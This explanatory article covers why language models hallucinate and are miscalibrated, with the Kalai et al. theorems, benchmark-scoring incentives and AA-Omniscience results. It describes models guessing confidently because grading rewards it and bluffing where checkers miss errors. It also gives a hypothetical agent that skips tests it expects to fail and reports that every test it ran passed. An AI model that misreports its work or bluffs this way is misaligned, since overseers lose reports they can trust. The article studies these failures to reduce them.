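# Hallucination and miscalibration as obstacles to both useful and honest AI

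## What hallucination, calibration and honesty mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false statements in the same assured tone as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. The models are also often miscalibrated, meaning the confidence they express does not match how often they are right. Both faults limit what people can safely use the models for and make it harder to treat a model as an honest source about the world or its own work.

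Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. Claude, made by Anthropic, wrongly answered that it most commonly stands for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave other wrong expansions, and none of the three replied that it did not know.

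A financial analyst who pays for such a chatbot must either spend time checking its answer or risk a larger loss by relying on it unchecked. Someone who needs truthful reports has a different problem. Suppose a model rewrites a company's software overnight, and in the morning a manager reads its summary, which says the new code works. The manager wants that claim to rest on what the model found when it tested the code. A model that can make up a stock exchange listing for a fund it has no information about can presumably also write a reassuring summary without evidence. Better answers about acronyms would satisfy the analyst but give the manager little reason to trust the summary.

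### How developers train a language model

Training usually has three stages, though developers mix and repeat them. The longest is pretraining, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next word and writes by picking likely ones, one after another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, and Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces some errors about such facts even when the text contains no mistakes.

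Next, people rate sample answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training, including training on human ratings, worsens their calibration even as the share of right answers rises.

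The last stage is reinforcement learning against a checker, which can be a program that runs the model's code, an answer key, a person or another model. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker scores only the output, not how the model arrived at it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, the model can gain points by guessing and can't lose any.

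### Honesty and accuracy

A hallucination, in the sense that matters here, is a false statement that a model presents as fact without suitable qualification. The field has no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. ("Confabulation" is a common synonym, although Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however one rephrases the question.)

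The qualification matters because it lets developers remove a hallucination either by making the statement true or by getting the model to mark it as doubtful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) builds its proposal on the second option. It treats a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis that the user can test.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, with the confidence one has, and not misleading by omission. Whether a statement is sincere depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true.

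Applying this to a program requires a stand-in for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to give a different one. It measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with that belief. The comparison can be useful even if consistency doesn't amount to belief in the human sense.

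Truth and belief can vary independently, so there are four cases, which Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, set out in a two-by-two table. Here it is for the summary "the new code works":

| | The code works | The code does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **The model believes the summary** | The tests passed, and rightly so | The tests passed but missed a fault: a sincere mistake |
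| **The model does not believe the summary** | The tests failed, but only because the tests were faulty | The tests failed because the code is broken |

A speaker can say something true without believing it. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true, because he believed it was false.

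Grading with an answer key would count Ibbieta's intended lie as correct. It would also count the model's report as wrong because its tests missed a fault, even though the model reported exactly what it had found. This is why Ren and colleagues object to developers who present factual benchmarks as tests of honesty, since a model that knows more scores higher on them without being more honest.

A speaker can also mislead by omission while saying only things that are true and that they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Similarly, in the overnight programmer example, a model could skip the tests it expected to fail and then report that "every test I ran passed". Ren and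 colleagues deliberately leave such cases out of their benchmark, so a model that scores well on it may still mislead people this way.

### Where a guess stated as fact falls

The four cases assume that the speaker either believes or disbelieves the statement, but much of what people call hallucination may fit neither description. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10", which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

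Published definitions differ on whether this answer is honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if the model considers no other answer more probable. If all dates are equally likely, "September 10" is honest by this definition, and so is any other date. Marsili proposes that a statement is insincere when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. By that standard the same answer is insincere, since the odds against it are 364 to 1. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of reporting, but the definition covers only matters on which that judgment is determinate, so it arguably excludes an outright guess.

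The disagreement comes from treating the answer as a bare date. Friedl and colleagues' definition suits a setting where everyone understands that the model has to name something. A user who reads "September 10" in a chat window has no such understanding and will take it as information. The disagreement is resolved if honesty requires speakers to show how confident they are, because a model could then honestly say "I don't know, but if you need a date, September 10", but not give the date alone. Giving the date alone still need not be a lie, since lying in the usual sense means saying something you think is false and wanting someone to believe it. Whether real hallucinations are guesses, lies or sincere mistakes depends on what goes on inside the models, which has to be studied by experiment.

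### Calibration and discrimination

A model's intrinsic confidence is how sure it is, as measured from its internal state or from how consistently it repeats an answer. Its stated confidence is how sure it says it is, in words or numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users see only the text.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination.

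Two models each answer 20 questions, and each gets 12 right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. Model B gives 90% to ten answers, of which 9 are right, and 30% to the other ten, of which 3 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's user can't tell which 8 answers are wrong because all 20 have the same confidence. B's user can act on the ten confident answers, expecting about one error, and look up the rest.

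The Brier score registers the difference. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{confidence}_i - \text{outcome}_i)^2$$

For Model A, the 12 right answers contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each and the 8 wrong ones contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each. The total is 4.8, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.24. For Model B, the confident group contributes 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.90 and the doubtful group contributes 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10. The total is 3.0, so the score is 0.15.

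A common alternative, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. It is zero for both models, so a developer could not tell them apart by that figure alone. Calibration error can also miss differences between real confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a signal based on the model's behaviour, a negligible difference. Yet the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration errors were measured on somewhat different sets of questions, so comparing them is only a rough guide.

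Discrimination alone is not enough either. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Model B scores about 0.81. If B attached 99% and 95% to its two groups instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would be unchanged. But the user would be wrong to trust the lower group, and B's Brier score would rise to about 0.37, worse than A's.

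Calibration is how well confidence matches outcomes, while honesty is how well stated confidence matches intrinsic confidence, so none of these measures is a measure of honesty. If a model is 90% sure by every internal measure and says so, but is right only half the time, it is honest but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call the errors a model makes when it is confident but wrong "honest mistakes", and think only more knowledge will remove them. They would object to Model A because a hedge attached to every answer carries no information about any particular one.

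Developers could publish calibration figures now, since most benchmarks already include the right answers and a model can supply a confidence for each of its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though all the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

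### Statements that nobody can check

Customers notice wrong answers, and developers have good commercial reasons to get rid of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that hallucinations by the most advanced models have decreased, but adds that researchers have documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty. The central question is how removing the errors that customers notice affects statements nobody can check.

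The hopeful view is that an accurate system will also be honest. Friedl and colleagues give this some formal support by proving that, in suitable environments, the best guesses of a sufficiently capable and well-informed system are always correct. Its honest answers are then the same as its true answers, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that training based only on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee that the model learns to answer honestly, even when every label is right. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. Either would earn a perfect score in training, but when code has a flaw too subtle for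 the engineer to notice, a model that predicts the engineer's conclusion will call the code correct. The theorem does not establish how likely this failure is, or whether methods that examine a model's internal state would do better.

A bluff is an answer that earns reward because the checker cannot show it to be wrong. Bluffs should matter most in hard-to-check tasks, where neither a program nor a quick expert review can establish the quality of the work. Retrieval, which gives a model documents or search results to answer from, raises a related worry. Yona and colleagues warn that a low error rate may reflect good search results and be weak evidence that the model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. If it can't, the problem shows when the search fails.

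If their assumptions hold, mathematical results can show which errors follow from a given way of training. Benchmarks can measure how often actual models guess or contradict themselves on questions with known answers. Studies of model internals can compare what a model represents with what it outputs, and controlled tests can show whether a remedy caused an improvement. Observing systems in use shows which errors reach people and what harm they do, though it tends to miss errors that nobody caught.

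## Mathematical results on why models guess

Pretraining leads a language model to guess about facts it has seen too rarely to learn, and grading by accuracy gives developers a reason not to correct this. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026 after a preprint in September 2025. They support the claim about pretraining with a theorem, and the claim about grading with arithmetic about exam scoring and an experiment with four commercial models.

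### Writing text and judging it

Pretraining produces some errors even when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and telling valid text from errors. Writing is harder, because a model that writes only valid text has in effect rejected every invalid candidate. A model whose probabilities do a poor job of separating valid statements from errors will therefore also write errors.

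To make this exact, divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A test that they call "is it valid" draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from E. The model can take this test without any further training. It marks a text as valid if the probability with which it would write that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and marks it as an error otherwise. Theorem 1 states:

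$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, concerns the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often such texts appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training distribution.

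The proof treats the two ways of failing the test separately. If the model marks an error as valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the 1/(2|E|) probability with which the test draws it. If the model marks valid texts as errors, it gives each of them a low probability even though they occur in the training distribution. When δ is small, the total probability the model gives to low-probability texts must be close to what the training distribution gives them. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest.

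The bound can be very close to the true error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the training source always answers birthday questions with a date, but the model has seen none of the answers and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error and misjudges the valid half of the test. In the version of the theorem for questions, |V| is the number of valid answers per question, here two (the right date and "I don't know"), and |E| is the number of wrong answers, here 364. No text passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

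Pretraining should keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, and training optimizes for such improvements.

The theorem also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. A model can misjudge whether an answer is valid because its design is poorly suited to the task. Language models, for example, process text in chunks of several letters, which can make them miscount letters. In a test reported in OpenAI's preprint, when asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and spells the word letter by letter, counts reliably. Better models can avoid such errors, but improving a model can't recover a birthday that its training text never mentioned.

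### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once in the collection. Turing's method estimates that the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new, because the number of people who appear once indicates how many others nearly appeared but didn't. Statisticians call the probability that the next statement is about somebody new the missing mass.

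A calibrated model reproduces this pattern. About 20% of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it never saw, because the same is true of about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the source. For each of those people, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right date. This reasoning leads to the best-known result from Kalai and colleagues, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

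The exact statement, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. The second term uses the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for luck in sampling and shrinks slowly as N grows. With a million examples, it is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a billion, it falls to 0.005 and the guarantee rises to about 19%. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded figure for very large training sets.

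Training does not depend on answers the model never saw, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random afterward. No learning method can therefore do better than chance on them. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. It memorizes every answer it has seen and assigns equal probability to each possible answer to every other question.

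Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains as often as the text does, but the text does not teach it to abstain on the questions it cannot answer itself. When somebody online writes that they don't know Zdan's birthday, their statement doesn't indicate whether the model knows the date.

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the singleton relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In their controlled simulations, hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved hallucination. Both results fit the theorem, but simulations of this size provide little evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model.

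Publishers, authors and indexes repeat the titles of articles and books many times, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, yet made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. That is compatible with the theorem, which sets only a minimum hallucination rate, but the singleton rate then doesn't explain some of the most damaging errors.

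### Why a truthful model should predict text badly

Under the theorem, a model can avoid errors if δ, its miscalibration, is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means agreement between the model's output and its training text, not between its confidence and its accuracy, so the statement is not a defence of overconfidence.

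A model that has memorized the answers to 80% of birthday questions and replies "I don't know" to the other 20% never makes an error. The training source answers those remaining questions with dates. All of the model's replies have probabilities above the threshold, but only 80% of the source's answers do, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from a singleton rate of 20% leaves zero, so the theorem no longer requires any errors. This model imitates text poorly, but its stated confidence could still be perfect, because it can claim to be certain of every date it gives and be right every time.

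Predicting text well and making truthful statements require different probabilities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the earlier paper that led to the singleton theorem, illustrates this conflict with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write such sentences, but a chatbot that generates the whole sentence unprompted has almost certainly made it up.

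Later training makes models less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as OpenAI charted for GPT-4. The theorem doesn't justify this loss, because a model that has to choose between A, B, C and D has no "I don't know" option to move probability to. Developers who want honest models have good reason to preserve or restore the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy while teaching it to stop imitating text it can't verify.

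### When guessing pays

Later training could in principle teach a pretrained model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when

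$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. With no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), answering earns 0.30 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess. With L = 3, answering earns an average of 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 points, so it should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea of using error penalties to control abstention to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Some exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

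Most tests of language models set L at zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations can get a 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older and much-cited benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for declining to answer.

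Accuracy alone doesn't fully measure a model's performance, as tests of two of OpenAI's smaller models show. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first didn't mention how they would score the answers, then told the models that only right answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring not mentioned** | | |
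| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Told to guess** | | |
| Right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. The instruction made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. About nine in ten of these additional answers were wrong, so most of its original abstentions were sensible.

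Guessing is provably the best strategy under accuracy grading, but this explains why today's models guess only if developers select and train models according to accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues assert this from knowledge of the industry but do not test it. The assertion is plausible, since launch announcements usually feature benchmark results. Still, three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and a company that regards accuracy as the wrong target can choose its models by another one. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that abstains often and accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

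### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. They also want developers to do this in mainstream benchmarks, since specialist hallucination tests have had little influence. When the question states the rule, a guess need not mislead anyone. A single model can also score best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. OpenAI's preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by varying the threshold and counting right and wrong answers.

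In February 2026 they tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a remedy for hallucination. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the user gets "I don't know".

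Each cell below gives the average score without the remedy and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
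| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The column for an unstated rule with no penalty shows ordinary accuracy, which the remedy lowers for every model. Grok 4's falls from 49% to 36%. But Grok 4's wrong answers also fall from 47% of all questions to 15%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, a reduction of about two thirds for each. These error rates are accuracy minus the score at L = 1, because that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy, even though users would want it.

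In the two columns where the question states the rule, the remedy raises every score. At L = 0, the gain comes from a second attempt and not from abstention. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining is pointless, and the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The comparison still shows that a system that is told the rule can switch between the two procedures and gain under either rule, while a system that isn't told must pick one procedure and lose under at least one rule.

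The remedy would also have improved scores under a hidden penalty. At L = 1, it raises GPT-5's score by 0.23 when the question omits the scoring rule but by only 0.12 when the question includes it, partly because stating the rule already improves the model's behaviour. Developers who wanted only to discourage guessing could deduct points for errors without stating the penalty. Stating it also lets them test whether a model adapts to different stakes, and removes the objection that the grader chose an arbitrary penalty after the fact.

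The four models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the remedy all four had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though each question came with an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident. At L = 9 the corresponding level is 90%. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, though the questions were unusually hard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to qualify for the set.

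The experiment changed the prompts and scoring but not the models. Other researchers have put the same incentives into training, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025).

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Even if models guess because of how people train and grade them, some theorists have argued that better training and grading could not, in principle, stop it. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The proof starts with a list of every model that a computer could run and a list of every possible question. It defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's,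 and so on down both lists. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a stronger version of the proof makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

The proof is valid, but it defines the right answers so that every model on its list gets some wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument, acknowledges that it presumes a standard of truth defined from outside the list of models. The proof therefore implies nothing about ordinary facts such as birthdays or court cases. Abstaining doesn't help, because if a model says "I don't know", the construction makes something else the right answer. The argument thus shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must assert falsehoods. It also doesn't establish how often users would encounter the failures. An infinite set of questions can still be vanishingly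 rare in practice, and a reply to this line of work is titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

The statistical argument applies more directly to real systems because it predicts a rate of hallucination. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. It concerned calibrated models in a setting without questions or abstention, and they expected later training to reduce hallucination but leave models somewhat less calibrated. They also saw no statistical reason for errors in systematic subjects such as arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The *Nature* paper adds questions and abstention to the theory and reaches the same conclusion.

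OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it used a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Any model can likewise avoid error on a computation it can't do, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message, by declining to try.

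Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting and find that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They trace hallucination to innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, even if it is badly calibrated. They also show that more training data alone cannot remove the problem for a model that continues to innovate.

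This result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. The assumption fits strangers' birthdays but not sums, since a model that has learned to add can produce true sums it has never seen. This is why the calculator in OpenAI's counterexample can constantly produce new statements without hallucinating. The two results otherwise agree. The database avoids hallucinating because it repeats what it contains and otherwise declines to answer.

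Hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the counterexample that shows this is a database, which can look up whether it holds an entry. It therefore reveals little about chatbots, because a neural network has no such index and people use chatbots largely because they combine and extend what they have read. OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how reliable its answers are. Capable models mostly get questions about things they partly know. How far such a model can reduce its false statements without refusing questions it could have answered depends on how well it can tell which questions those are, and none of these theorems quantifies that.

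### Where the scoring remedy runs out

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. The right confidence threshold for answering also varies with the harm an error could do. In their example, a made-up acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could do much more. Open rubrics, which state the scoring rule, do not test whether a model that has learned only to follow stated thresholds can infer the stakes when none are given.

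The remedy also needs an answer key, since a grader must be able to identify errors to deduct points for them. SimpleQA has a good key because OpenAI accepted only questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. By contrast, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found faults in 6.49% of MMLU questions, including 57% of those on virology. High penalties discourage guessing, but they also magnify the effect of errors in the key. If every fault meant a wrong key, a model that answered all of MMLU correctly would score 0.74 at L = 3 and only 0.35 at L = 9.

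For much paid work there is no key at all, only a checker who catches some errors. The guessing rule extends easily to this case. Suppose the checker catches a fraction q of wrong answers and accepts the rest as right. The expected score for answering becomes

$$1 - (1-p)(1+L)\,q$$

With a 30% chance of being right and a penalty of 3, the expected score for answering is −1.80 if the checker catches every wrong answer, as before. If the checker catches fewer than about 36% of wrong answers, the expected score is above zero, and the model does better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers that threshold to about 14%, but where checking is good, it also discourages answers that are 85% likely to be right. If the checker catches no wrong answers, the penalty has no effect. Checking is already imperfect even in subjects with definite answers. Kalai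 and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems.

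## Benchmark measurements of guessing and of honesty

A benchmark can measure guessing directly when its questions have a reliable answer key. A grader reports how many of a model's replies are right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched AA-Omniscience for this purpose, with difficult factual questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The firm argues that attempting something that might fail is useful in programming, but that a model should never make up a fact.

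### What the hallucination rate counts

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives each model an accuracy score and a "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Right answers are not counted, so a model that knows a great deal can have the highest accuracy and still guess on most of the questions it can't answer.

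Google's Gemini 3 Pro did this in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above the previous leader, Grok 4, and a hallucination rate of 88%. At those rates, out of 100 questions the model would answer 53 correctly and about 41 incorrectly (88% of the other 47), and leave about 6 unanswered.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Only four of the 40 models in that first round scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By 1 November 2026 the best score had risen to 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

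Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. In late October 2026, the firm reported hallucination rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers), and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

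The number of wrong answers is the hallucination rate times the number of questions the model did not get right. With accuracy *a* (in percent) and hallucination rate *h* (as a fraction), a model gives *h*(100 − *a*) wrong answers per 100 questions, and its net score is *a* − *h*(100 − *a*). Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 0.5 and a net score of 48, so *a* − 0.5(100 − *a*) = 48, which gives an accuracy of about 65%. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59%.

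| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 17 | 37 |
| Errors as a share of right and wrong answers | 21% | 7% |

Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. An analyst who must check every answer anyway might choose Opus. Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on the answers unchecked, because one in 14 of its answers is wrong, compared with one in five for Opus.

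### Where the improvement came from

Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models encoding more facts, and little from models getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They expect that reducing errors by withholding uncertain answers will also remove many right ones. In their simulation, which uses a confidence signal of typical quality, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding 52% of its right answers. They also plotted published results from SimpleQA Verified, which Haas and colleagues released in 2025 as a corrected subset of the SimpleQA questions. Most leading models almost never declined to answer. The few that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors.

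Google's newer models fit this account less well. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, right answers per 100 questions rose by about 6 while wrong answers fell by about 36. Random abstention could not have produced that change. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld a third of its answers at random, it would have been left with about 35 right and 28 wrong, compared with Carbon's 59 and 5. Carbon must have more knowledge, be better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly, or both. Carbon was tested on a later, harder version of the benchmark, so the figures understate the gain in knowledge by an unknown amount. Still, the 2025 results would not have led one to expect such a large drop in errors with no loss of accuracy.

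A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate is not an achievement by itself. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate has to be read together with accuracy, and the net score combines the two using one particular penalty.

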